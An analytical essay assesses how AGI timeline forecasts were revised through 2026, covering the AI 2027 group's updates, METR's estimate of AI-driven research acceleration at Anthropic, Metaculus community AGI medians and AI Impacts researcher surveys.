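A rough calculation shows how much each change matters. Suppose AI can now do one-hour tasks at the required success rate, and a working year has 2,000 hours. Reaching three-year tasks takes about 12.5 doublings, or 69 months if each takes five and a half months. Shortening the doubling time to four months reduces the wait to 50 months, and also lowering the requirement to one-year tasks reduces it to 44. The group's actual forecasting model lets doublings speed up, so its dates are earlier, but here too the measured trend probably mattered more than Kokotajlo's impression of one AI model.

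Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of what it would take to reach AC but kept the definition of AC the same, so he wasn't moving the goalposts, though it might look that way. The change is still hard for others to assess, because "impressiveness" isn't a measurement.

Other forecasters were similarly surprised. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Her 20th-to-80th percentile range was 15 to 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, up from a previous record of about five. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, since the measurement's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

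By August the group preferred a different method, which was to forecast when coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, would be large enough for AC. The group assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's best guesses were that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that uplift would be 20 at AC. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, putting AC around May 2028.

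The starting figure was very uncertain. Anthropic employees had reported an average uplift of 4, while the low end of METR's estimates was 1.04. The same formula puts AC in September 2027 if the true figure was 4, and around May 2029 if it was 1.2. These dates are less than two years apart despite the very different inputs, so this method depends less on a single doubtful assumption than the one titotal criticized.

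Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, time horizons and company revenue all gave him nearly the same date for AC, and he became more confident as a result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three methods himself. He did so before seeing the results, but he already had a date in mind. The group acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

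### Marking their own scenario

The group also graded the scenario against events and based forecasts on the results. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that events were moving at 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August the group raised this to 70–90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AC would arrive in mid-2027.

Some of the rise may have come from changes in which predictions the group counted. In August it dropped older ones, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. That was reasonable, since old predictions reveal little about the current pace. But the two percentages come from different sets of predictions, so readers can't treat the whole gap between them as acceleration.

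The scenario's worst numerical miss was on how much the public cared about AI. The survey chosen to measure this showed no progress, and the authors wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, because AI seemed much more salient to them than it had a year earlier. A reader objected that the prediction had failed in spirit too, and that the authors' impressions came from people who tend to get excited about AI. One author agreed that readers should trust the survey over such impressions. He also thought the group should perhaps have left the category out, because public awareness doesn't affect how fast AI improves. The point is sensible, but it would have been more convincing before the miss, and leaving the category out would have made the scenario look more accurate. The group kept it in the August score.

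Steve Newman, a software engineer who helped create what became Google Docs, pointed to the scenario's low score for coding speed-up as a more important weakness. The rest of the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. Revenue and benchmark scores could keep pace with the scenario even if AI did little to speed up that research, and the average would hide the shortfall.

The group explained that it had revised its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, when the scenario starts. Reality had begun further behind than they realized, so "pace" was a poor description of the gap. They agreed that reality was behind schedule on this measure, so by their own account the most important part of the scenario was among the parts furthest behind.

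### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

Three months later the authors concluded that the same part was ahead of schedule. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, a small METR team worked at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

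The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

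METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers.

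Lifland and colleagues calculated a speed-up of 1.7. One way to get this from these figures is to take 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale, since 2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.7. By their estimate, AI was speeding up progress this much five months earlier than in the scenario. In Kokotajlo's model, the chance of this had been less than 4%.

Before the report, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would exist before 2029. SAR means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. On November 10, all the forecasters said that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately and substantially slowed development.

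| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in the speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much each gain in capability adds to the speed-up | July or December 2027 |
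| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if AI research can accelerate without more hardware | Sometime in 2027 |
| The August model, keeping only simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method deserves the least trust. If a model gave an event less than a 4% chance, the simulations that match the event are unusual and may match it for the wrong reasons. The authors noticed part of this problem. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later. They then looked for the cause of the model's error in its inputs and structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions.

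A forecaster can reasonably change her date before she knows why her model failed, but until she knows, she has little reason to trust the repaired model's forecast for next year. In August Lifland had moved his AC forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, though by less than in 2025 because the new model was better tested. He expected such mistakes to make his dates too early, but the one that turned up had made them too late.

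### Did they change too much in November?

Anyone who took seriously the 4% chance that the speed-up was at least 1.7 should have needed strong evidence to believe it. If they thought METR's report was five times as likely with a speed-up that large as without one, their probability should have risen to 17%. Reaching even odds would have required a Bayes factor of 24. A factor that large is hard to justify, because METR itself thought the true value of its estimate might be 1.3, which would leave AI responsible for a speed-up of only about 1.2.

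The forecasters can answer that the 4% came from a model and that they never fully believed it. Someone who actually assigned a large speed-up a 15% probability needs a Bayes factor of only about 6. They also say that METR's report was the biggest single influence among many. Both answers are reasonable, but they imply that the forecasts published in August were too confident.

Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings and then changed his mind. He argues that Anthropic's researchers probably had much more computing power for experiments, which METR had not ruled out as a cause of the measured speedup. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend speeds up progress by a factor of 1.24. If Anthropic's compute doubled in this way, everything else, including AI's help, would account for a factor of only about 1.5 out of the measured 1.9. A company whose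 researchers become more productive also has good reason to give them more computing power, so the two causes would tend to appear together.

Tadepalli also distrusts employees' reports of their own speed-up, which had reached 12-fold in informal polls at Anthropic by October. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep using frontier AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times for each researcher, and only 1.10 to 1.12 times for overall progress. He thinks the true effect is larger, but not by much. These figures come from a different company and a different comparison, so they weaken the estimate for Anthropic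 but don't refute it.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a broader criticism using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the AI 2027 scenario's time horizon was more than 110 times as long as the one either company found on its own real-world work. That conflicts less with METR's estimate than it seems, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and Naam is writing about messy ones. The disagreement is over whether fast progress on well-specified tasks will soon produce AI that can do messy ones, which the November forecast depends on.

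Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought much of the update should have come months earlier. He asked why anyone had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. But he also worried that some people were now overreacting, and he put the chance of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%. The group's model could produce a 2027 date with faster inputs than the group had chosen. In *Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analyst entered a doubling time of one month and got SAR in January or February 2027.

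### The path as a whole

One way to judge the revisions is to compare them with how far the passing of time alone would have moved a forecast. In the eleven months from February 2025 to January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later. Over the same period, Ben, the invented forecaster who knew the hazard rate, would have moved his median eleven months later, and Clara, who didn't know the rate, would have moved hers about 22 months. Kokotajlo moved further than either, so he needed new evidence to justify the revision, and he had some in the summer's ordinary progress.

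The April reversal then cancelled most of the extra delay. From April 2025 to April 2026, his median moved from 2028 to about mid-2029, so AGI stayed roughly three years away, as it would have for Ben. A reader who checked only once a year would have seen this net change but missed the long shift to later dates and the sudden move back.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had both repeatedly moved their dates earlier before 2025. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018, as best he can reconstruct it, and fell to 2027 within five years. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. Lifland admits that he has forgotten exactly why he shortened his timelines in January 2024, and that he shortened them again that summer at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter ones.

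The belief-movement test can't show whether the authors changed their minds too often, because most of this record consists of medians. Changes of milestone also make their forecasts harder to compare. They forecast a superhuman coder in April 2025, then switched to AC, which is similar but somewhat easier to reach, and in November 2026 they wrote mostly about SAR. Switching to an easier milestone should bring the date forward, but their coding dates moved later, so the switch didn't cause the 2025 delay and may have made it look slightly smaller.

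They have been more consistent about AGI, for which they have used Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) throughout the period, but their descriptions of TED-AI have varied. They have described it as matching or exceeding top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, as better than top experts, and as able to automate all white-collar work. An AI could plausibly match top experts at cognitive tasks some time before it could automate all white-collar work. If that happens in 2027, they will need to have said beforehand which description counts.

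Of the five questions about revisions, they do worst on the one about the announcement. They knew how much trouble a year in a title had caused, yet they titled the November post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The post itself gave only a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Marcus's complaint that the headline sounds more certain than the forecast applies here too.

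### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The group's August 2026 update reported slightly shorter timelines, but even this change is hard to interpret because the group also decided that month to assume the fastest technically feasible development. If some earlier forecasts allowed for slowdowns, removing that allowance would shorten them a little without any new evidence about AI.

The November forecast had assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". On November 30 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he calls this delay "very substantial" for a race in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months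 apart. Taken literally, the forecast's condition failed within three weeks, so the forecast no longer applied.

The forecasters didn't use the six-week delay as an excuse. The next day, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this was slightly too low. The estimate was small because Anthropic was continuing its other research, which the model counts as progress. If 2027 ends without SAR, the authors can't now blame the delay.

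He also estimated how much two other measures would delay SAR and TED-AI. Anthropic had said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next. If that continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four. Amodei had also proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If such a law started in January 2027, it would delay SAR by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months.

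With these figures, a critic can add the delays to the forecast and check whether it still failed, so the condition protects the forecast much less from criticism. But the figures come from the group's own modeling, which had badly underestimated AI's effect on research a few weeks earlier. Some slowdowns are also hard to quantify. A reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and nobody outside the company can easily estimate how many days of delay that causes.

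A larger slowdown would make the forecast untestable. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but he wants companies to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". The AI 2027 group goes further and wants AI research paused as soon as possible. If that happens, nobody will find out whether SAR would have arrived in 2027 without a pause. Publishing such a forecast isn't dishonest, since people who warn of a danger usually hope to prevent it, and a government deciding whether to impose a slowdown needs a forecast of what happens without one. But the group could easily publish a second forecast that allows for the possibility of a slowdown, which could be tested whatever governments and companies do.

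As of December 5, 2026, the year 2027 has not begun, so nobody can yet say that the scenario's year was wrong, and the November forecast is less than a month old. If 2028 begins with neither SAR nor a major slowdown, all the forecasters will have been wrong about something they called likely. The absence of TED-AI would be weaker evidence against their forecasts, because they had put its chances nearer to even. If TED-AI arrives in 2027, the year in the scenario's title will have been right, and every AGI median in the table from February 2025 onward will have been too late.

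## The Metaculus community forecasts

Kokotajlo and Lifland explain their revisions, so readers can dispute them, but the best-known crowd forecasts of AGI come without explanations because they pool the views of nearly 2,000 people who didn't have to agree. These forecasts are from Metaculus, a website that collects predictions from anyone who registers and scores them once the answer is clear. Two of its questions are about when general AI will arrive. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date for one of them moved about 26 years earlier, and both medians have since moved later and then earlier again.

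### How the crowd's date comes about

On a date question, each forecaster spreads probability over the possible dates and can change the forecast at any time. Metaculus publishes a Community Prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts and ignores bots by default. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, forecasters stake no money and compete for leaderboard places, medals and tournament prizes.

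Metaculus gives recent forecasts extra weight when it calculates the community's date. It takes each person's latest forecast, numbers them from oldest to newest, and weights forecast number n in proportion to e^√n. If 1,900 people have made forecasts, the newest 60 carry about half the total weight. The date can therefore respond to news even if most forecasters haven't updated their forecasts for a year, but a few dozen people can move it a long way.

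A crowd's forecast can also change without anyone changing their mind. In an example from the site's FAQ, Alex gives an event 80% and Bailey gives it 60%, for a combined forecast of 70%. Cedar then joins with 20%, and the combined forecast falls to 60%. When Bailey withdraws, it falls to 50%.

The scoring may also affect who takes part. Both AGI questions can stay open until the end of 2199, and forecasters get no final score until AGI arrives or that date passes. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 has little to gain from forecasting it, so those who take part may tend to expect earlier dates.

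### Two questions and eight tests

The older question, usually called the weak one, opened on January 18, 2020. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) set four tests. The strong question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened on August 23 with four harder ones. The table gives the strong tests in an older wording, taken from a copy on the forecasting site Manifold, also titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

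| | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to unmask the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a set of exam-style questions across many fields |
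| Mathematics or coding | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the coding benchmark APPS, with one attempt each |
| Acting | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions |

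For each question, a single system must pass all four tests on the question's list and be integrated enough to explain its answers or report what it is doing. The weak tasks are easy for a typical college-educated person, while the strong tasks only have to be possible for some humans.

The strong question resolves if someone demonstrates a system that passes every test, if its developers credibly state that it would pass, or if a committee of the question's author and two AI experts decides by majority vote that it would. The official date is the day the developers first described the system in public, which may be well before anyone judges that it passed.

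Neither list requires an AI to match humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The tasks are short, so an AI might pass all eight tests and still be unable to do an office job for a month. An AI that could do every office job might also fail the strong question's tests because it can't build a model car. Traders in a tiny, undated Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance at 76% that whatever AI resolves the strong question will not deserve the name AGI.

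### Where the medians have been

| When | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Not yet open |
| August 2020 | 2032 | |
| October 2021 | 2047 | |
| Around spring 2022 | October 2042, then 2036 | Mid-2057 |
| By July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Start of 2025 | | July 2031 |
| About mid-2025 | | July 2032 |
| Late October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 |
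| January 29, 2026 | | November 2033 |
| March 15, 2026 | | September 2032 |
| Between mid-May and late July 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 |

Most of the early figures come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The 2032 and 2047 figures come from forum comments in spring 2022 that didn't say which question they meant. They fit the weak question much better, because the strong question had been open for barely a week at the end of August 2020 and its forecast was 2057 around the time of the comments. Wiblin gives the strong question's medians for the start of 2025 and for January 2026. The September 2032 figure comes from a copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* saved in March 2026, and the newest pair comes from a Metaculus listing in which both questions were still open.

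The weak AGI question's median forecast was at one point October 18, 2025, according to the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, and at another point January 2026. Both dates passed without the question resolving. On October 29, 2025, the median was two years away.

The crowd had given only even odds for each date, so neither miss refutes it, although a headline saying that it "predicts human-like AI by 2026" omits those odds. The misses are also provisional, because Metaculus asks forecasters to predict when an AI will satisfy the criteria but may settle that only later, when the evidence is conclusive. Delays are common. The person who wrote many of the site's AI questions once promised to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within a few weeks, but he hadn't done so eighteen months later.

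### Evidence or mood

Good evidence supported the biggest change, in 2022 and 2023. Language models had begun to do things that much of the crowd had expected to take decades, including some on the weak question's list. A revision of that size still counts against the earlier forecast. If the crowd gave the weak question a 10% chance of resolving by January 2026 when its median was 2042, then by Carlsmith's rule it should have put the chance of ever raising that figure to 50% at one in five at most, yet it raised it that far in about a year.

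The swing of 2025 and 2026 is harder to explain by evidence alone, because AI improved steadily throughout it by one measure. The strong median moved 28 months later between the start of 2025 and late January 2026, then moved three years earlier over about the next half year. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that the benchmark-based Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising over this whole period at the faster pace that began in September 2024.

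Steady progress can still disappoint someone who, like Greenblatt, expected it to speed up. Benchmarks also don't capture everything, and the first reasoning models, trained to think at length before answering, turned out not to be much better at messy practical tasks. Coding agents then became useful around December 2025, and this progress in coding led the AI Futures Project to shorten its timelines. These were real surprises in both directions. But Wiblin, who explained the longer timelines in January 2026 just as opinion was reversing, also thinks moods about AI since 2021 have swung "somewhat independently of the underlying technical reality".

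The Metaculus community forecasts can't settle whether a revision is rational updating or goalpost-moving. Of the five questions to ask about a revision, Metaculus does very well on whether the change was announced, because it records every movement of the median next to fixed criteria. It does badly on whether a cause was named. Members can propose "key factors" that would move a date, but in late October 2025 the two with the most votes on the weak question were a Chinese war over Taiwan and an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna. A factor about delays in power supply and export controls on chips had no votes.

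### New people

Part of any change in the median may come from new forecasters. When the weak median fell to 2036 in spring 2022, the number of forecasters had grown from 284 to 354 in a month. If none of the original 284 had updated their forecasts, the 70 newcomers would have had almost nine-tenths of the weight under Metaculus's formula. Many of the original forecasters surely updated too, so the newcomers' share was smaller, but the published median doesn't separate the two groups.

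The distinction matters because people choose when to join. Someone who registers to make a forecast after hearing alarming news about AI probably isn't typical of those who heard the same news and did nothing. The newcomers may have understood the news better than the existing members, or they may have followed a panic. Mistaken newcomers to a real-money market would lose some of their money to people who knew better, but on Metaculus they lose points, and on these questions they won't lose them for years.

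The number of forecasters on Metaculus' strong question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), grew from 1,499 in a copy from February 2025 or earlier to about 1,900 by mid-2026. Without a chart of the same people over time, nobody can say how much of the swing in the forecast over that period came from forecasters changing their minds rather than from new ones joining.

AI systems could be the next large group of newcomers. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Metaculus excludes bots from the AGI medians by default, but human members can still ask an AI what to enter.

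### The tests or the idea

The median forecast date for weak AGI passed twice without the question resolving, partly because of its detailed criteria. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who writes widely about AI, posted that AI had met three of the four tests for weak AGI and only the Atari game remained. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT.

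Those are three different systems, but the question requires a single one. The SAT condition also limits how many SAT exams can be in the training data, and AI companies rarely disclose what they train on. Companies earn nothing by having their flagship models explore 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, so that condition could stay unmet because nobody tries it.

The Turing test may be less settled than Mollick suggests. The forum post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the hardest of the four tests because it is the only one with an opponent. Other forecasters have pointed out that a judge could immediately identify a commercial chatbot by asking how to make a chemical weapon, since it would refuse with a lecture. The prize can't settle the matter because the contest has ended. Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver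 medal for an AI*, as ambiguous.

A careful forecaster would allow for all this and give a later date than for the abilities themselves, but it isn't clear that many do. In one online argument, a critic called the median forecasts, then 2027 for the weak question and 2032 for the strong one, "highly unreasonable" given the Turing test and the SAT condition. He thought people on a leading forecasting site ought to be reading the criteria. Another participant doubted that they were and suspected that some were forecasting their own idea of AGI.

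The site's other medians are some evidence that the second participant was right. In October 2025 the crowd expected the first superintelligent AI about 33 months after weak AGI. Adding that to the weak AGI median gives July 2030, almost three years before the strong AGI median of June 2033. In mid-2026 the same sum gave January 2030, ten months before the strong AGI median. Taken at face value, these forecasts imply that superintelligence would arrive before an AI that can chat for two hours, pass exams, write code and build a model car.

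The simplest explanation is that people forecast the superintelligence question from their own idea of "superintelligent AI", but forecast the strong question from its list of tests. There are also more innocent explanations. Medians don't add up exactly, only about 350 people answered the superintelligence question, and a superintelligence might exist for some time before anyone has it assemble the model Ferrari that the strong question requires.

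A change of wording makes the weak question even harder to interpret. It originally defined "an artificial general intelligence" as a system that passes the four tests. By March 2023, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023) used nearly the same tests to define only an "AI system", which its title described as weakly general.

Metaculus changed the question's name but kept the test, which is much better than the usual goalpost-moving, where the test changes under the same name. A forecast from early 2020 still refers to the same event, and by renaming the question the site acknowledged that the old name overstated what passing the test would show. The renaming came before any AI had passed, and the strong question already offered a harder standard with its own public record. If an AI passes the weak tests in 2027 and sceptics reply that it is only weakly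 general, they will be using a description that has been in the question's title for years.

The new name was harmless only if people were forecasting the tests. Anyone forecasting AGI in the full sense had a reason to move to an earlier date when the name changed, without having learned anything about AI. The question's background section still encourages people to confuse the tests with AGI, since it opens with surveys that asked researchers about "high level machine intelligence". People read the background first, even though under Metaculus's rules it doesn't affect how a question resolves.

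Metaculus is cautious about editing the criteria. Its administrators may clarify an open question if it is new, if its conditions conflict, or if they can add detail without substantially changing the meaning. Otherwise they often prefer to declare it ambiguous or annul it, in which case nobody gets a score. This protects forecasters from having the criteria change after they have made their predictions, but the weak question could run for years and end without an answer.

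### Did the medians drift predictably?

The weak median changed direction four times between 2020 and mid-2026. It fell, rose, fell, rose and fell again, so anyone who expected the latest direction to continue would have been wrong each time. The drift can still look steady within a single year. For example, the strong median was later at each of four readings between the start of 2025 and January 2026.

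Some of that shift would have come from the passage of time alone. Over those 13 months, Ben, who knows his hazard rate, would have moved his median 13 months later, and Clara, who doesn't know hers, would have moved her median about 26 months later, compared with 28 for the crowd. The weak median moved much less, by 20 months in the three years from mid-2023 to mid-2026. Anna, who spread her probability evenly over a fixed period, would have moved hers by almost as much, 18 months.

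The community median can also drift because forecasters update at different times. If they all react sensibly to the same news but log in on different days, the median will move in one direction for weeks. An observer could predict this movement, even though no individual has updated badly. Metaculus reduces the problem by giving recent forecasts heavy weight, but doesn't remove it.

Following one fixed claim as the forecasts changed is a fairer test of whether the crowd respected conservation of expected evidence. Metaculus publishes quartiles as well as medians, and these give a rough estimate of the probability the crowd gave to the strong question resolving by November 8, 2030. The estimates in the last column assume that probability is spread evenly between neighboring quartiles.

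| Strong forecast as of | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by | Implied chance by November 8, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 or earlier | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 | 52% |
| About mid-2025 | November 2027 | July 2032 | December 2041 | 41% |
| Late October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 | 36% |
| Mid-2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 | 50% |

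The median moved by more than three years in one direction and more than two and a half in the other, while the probability of this claim fell by 16 percentage points and rose by 14. Because the distribution is so wide, a modest change of opinion moves the median a long way.

Time alone explains only part of the fall. With a constant hazard rate, 52% would have slipped to about 47% by late October 2025, so a rational forecaster would have needed bad news to drop the other 11 points. By Augenblick and Rabin's measure, the total movement is about 0.03, and the crowd ended as uncertain as it began. That is slightly more movement than a rational forecaster would show on average, but far too little to be strong evidence of irrational updating. More frequent readings would show more movement, and a total of 0.03 doesn't rule out that mood caused much of the fall.

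### The record on questions that have resolved

The crowd's AGI dates are more credible if it has forecast other AI questions well. Metaculus examined 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI and found that the crowd's average Brier score was 0.207. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On 88 questions about dates or quantities, the crowd scored 0.096 by a similar measure, while spreading probability evenly over the allowed range would have scored 0.172.

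Critics had described the yes-or-no forecasts as close to chance. Metaculus fairly replied that hard questions produce poor scores, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than 0.207, on average, on events whose true chance is between about 30% and 70%. But Metaculus was evaluating its own forecasts, and an even spread is an easy baseline to beat. Metaculus also warned that a good record across many AI questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on a particular one, such as when AGI will arrive.

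In an earlier analysis, the forecaster Charles Dillon, whose work Metaculus recommends alongside its own, examined in which direction the crowd erred. He covered all 259 AI questions then on the site, many of them unresolved. For the 41 questions about whether a development would happen by a given date, the crowd's forecasts implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of so few happening would be only about 2.5% under those forecasts. They weren't independent, because a slow year for AI delays many developments at once, so this is weak evidence that the crowd expected too much.

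The date questions seemed to show the opposite, mostly because of which ones had resolved. Six of the seven resolved earlier than the crowd expected, but when questions run for decades, the first to resolve are bound to be those whose events came early. Among the date questions that the crowd had thought at least 75% likely to resolve by then, only two out of five had.

The clearest fault was overconfidence. On 16 questions about quantities, the answer should have fallen within the middle half of the crowd's distribution about eight times, but it did so only twice. Progress was faster than expected in eight of the 14 misses and slower in six. In some cases, progress on a benchmark stalled because nobody seemed to have tried it, or a result met the technical conditions but its creators never submitted it to a journal as the question required. The weak AGI question has the same problem, since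 nobody has claimed its Atari game requirement.

More recently, forecasters in general have erred the other way. Todd found that most groups underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most. So a reader can't correct the Metaculus dates by adding or subtracting a standard number of years. The yes-or-no questions in the earlier analysis also ran for less than a year, with a median of 77 days, so they are a poor guide to how well the same crowd forecasts something four years away.

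## Surveys of AI researchers and superforecasters

AI researchers and superforecasters have recently expected too little of AI, the opposite of Herbert Simon's mistake. AI Impacts has the longest record of researchers' expectations, from surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

### Different people each time

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 survey. The team contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is stricter than AGI because it includes physical work and low cost. Other respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table shows when the combined forecasts reached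 a 50% probability.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the median forecast for when AI could outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out between the two, and many researchers probably changed their minds, but AI Impacts also surveyed a different group of people. In 2023 it invited authors from six publication venues instead of two and received nearly four times as many replies. As on Metaculus, newcomers could have moved the median earlier even if nobody had reconsidered.

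Surveying the same people twice shows whether individuals updated. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a small survey in late 2019 of people who had also answered in 2016. Their combined date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, but the sample was so small that this could easily be chance. Their forecasts for several nearer milestones moved earlier. If the pattern is real, these researchers thought particular skills were coming faster but did not conclude that human-level AI was closer.

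The wording of the question affects forecasts far more than the year of the survey. In 2023, researchers expected machines to be able to do every occupation 69 years after they could do every task, even though occupations consist of tasks. That gap is five times as large as the shift between the two surveys. AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random, so the gap comes from the way they were asked rather than from differences between respondents. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to think about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last automated, which may have made full automation seem more distant.

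A gap this large makes it hard to take either date literally, but the direction of change looks more reliable. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected wait fell by a little over a third in both cases, from 38 years to 24 for every task and from 142 years to 93 for every occupation.

Even the published year depends partly on the analyst's choices. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst then has to fit a curve to each respondent's answers and decide how to combine thousands of curves.

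### Thirty years in less than two

In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers, and in September 2026 it published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The median date they gave for AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054, roughly thirty years away. AI solved such a problem, about the equations that describe how fluids flow, in the month the results were published, less than two years after the survey.

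An OpenAI model had also disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, and in July an Anthropic employee announced that AI had settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra (Fortune, 2026). By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

AI researchers hadn't always underestimated the pace of progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing school essays, with what AI could do about six years later, and found that the researchers had got the overall pace "just right". Someone who read that in 2023 would have had little reason to assume that researchers' dates were too late.

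In 2023, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of surpassing people at every task by 2047, and in the next survey they put the mathematical breakthrough at 2054. The two surveys had different respondents, but many researchers seem to have expected the breakthrough to come at about the same time as human-level AI, or later. A researcher who believed that can't now say that the breakthrough was always going to come first. Either human-level AI is much closer than he thought, or he was wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive. The less confident he was of either belief, the more he should revise it.

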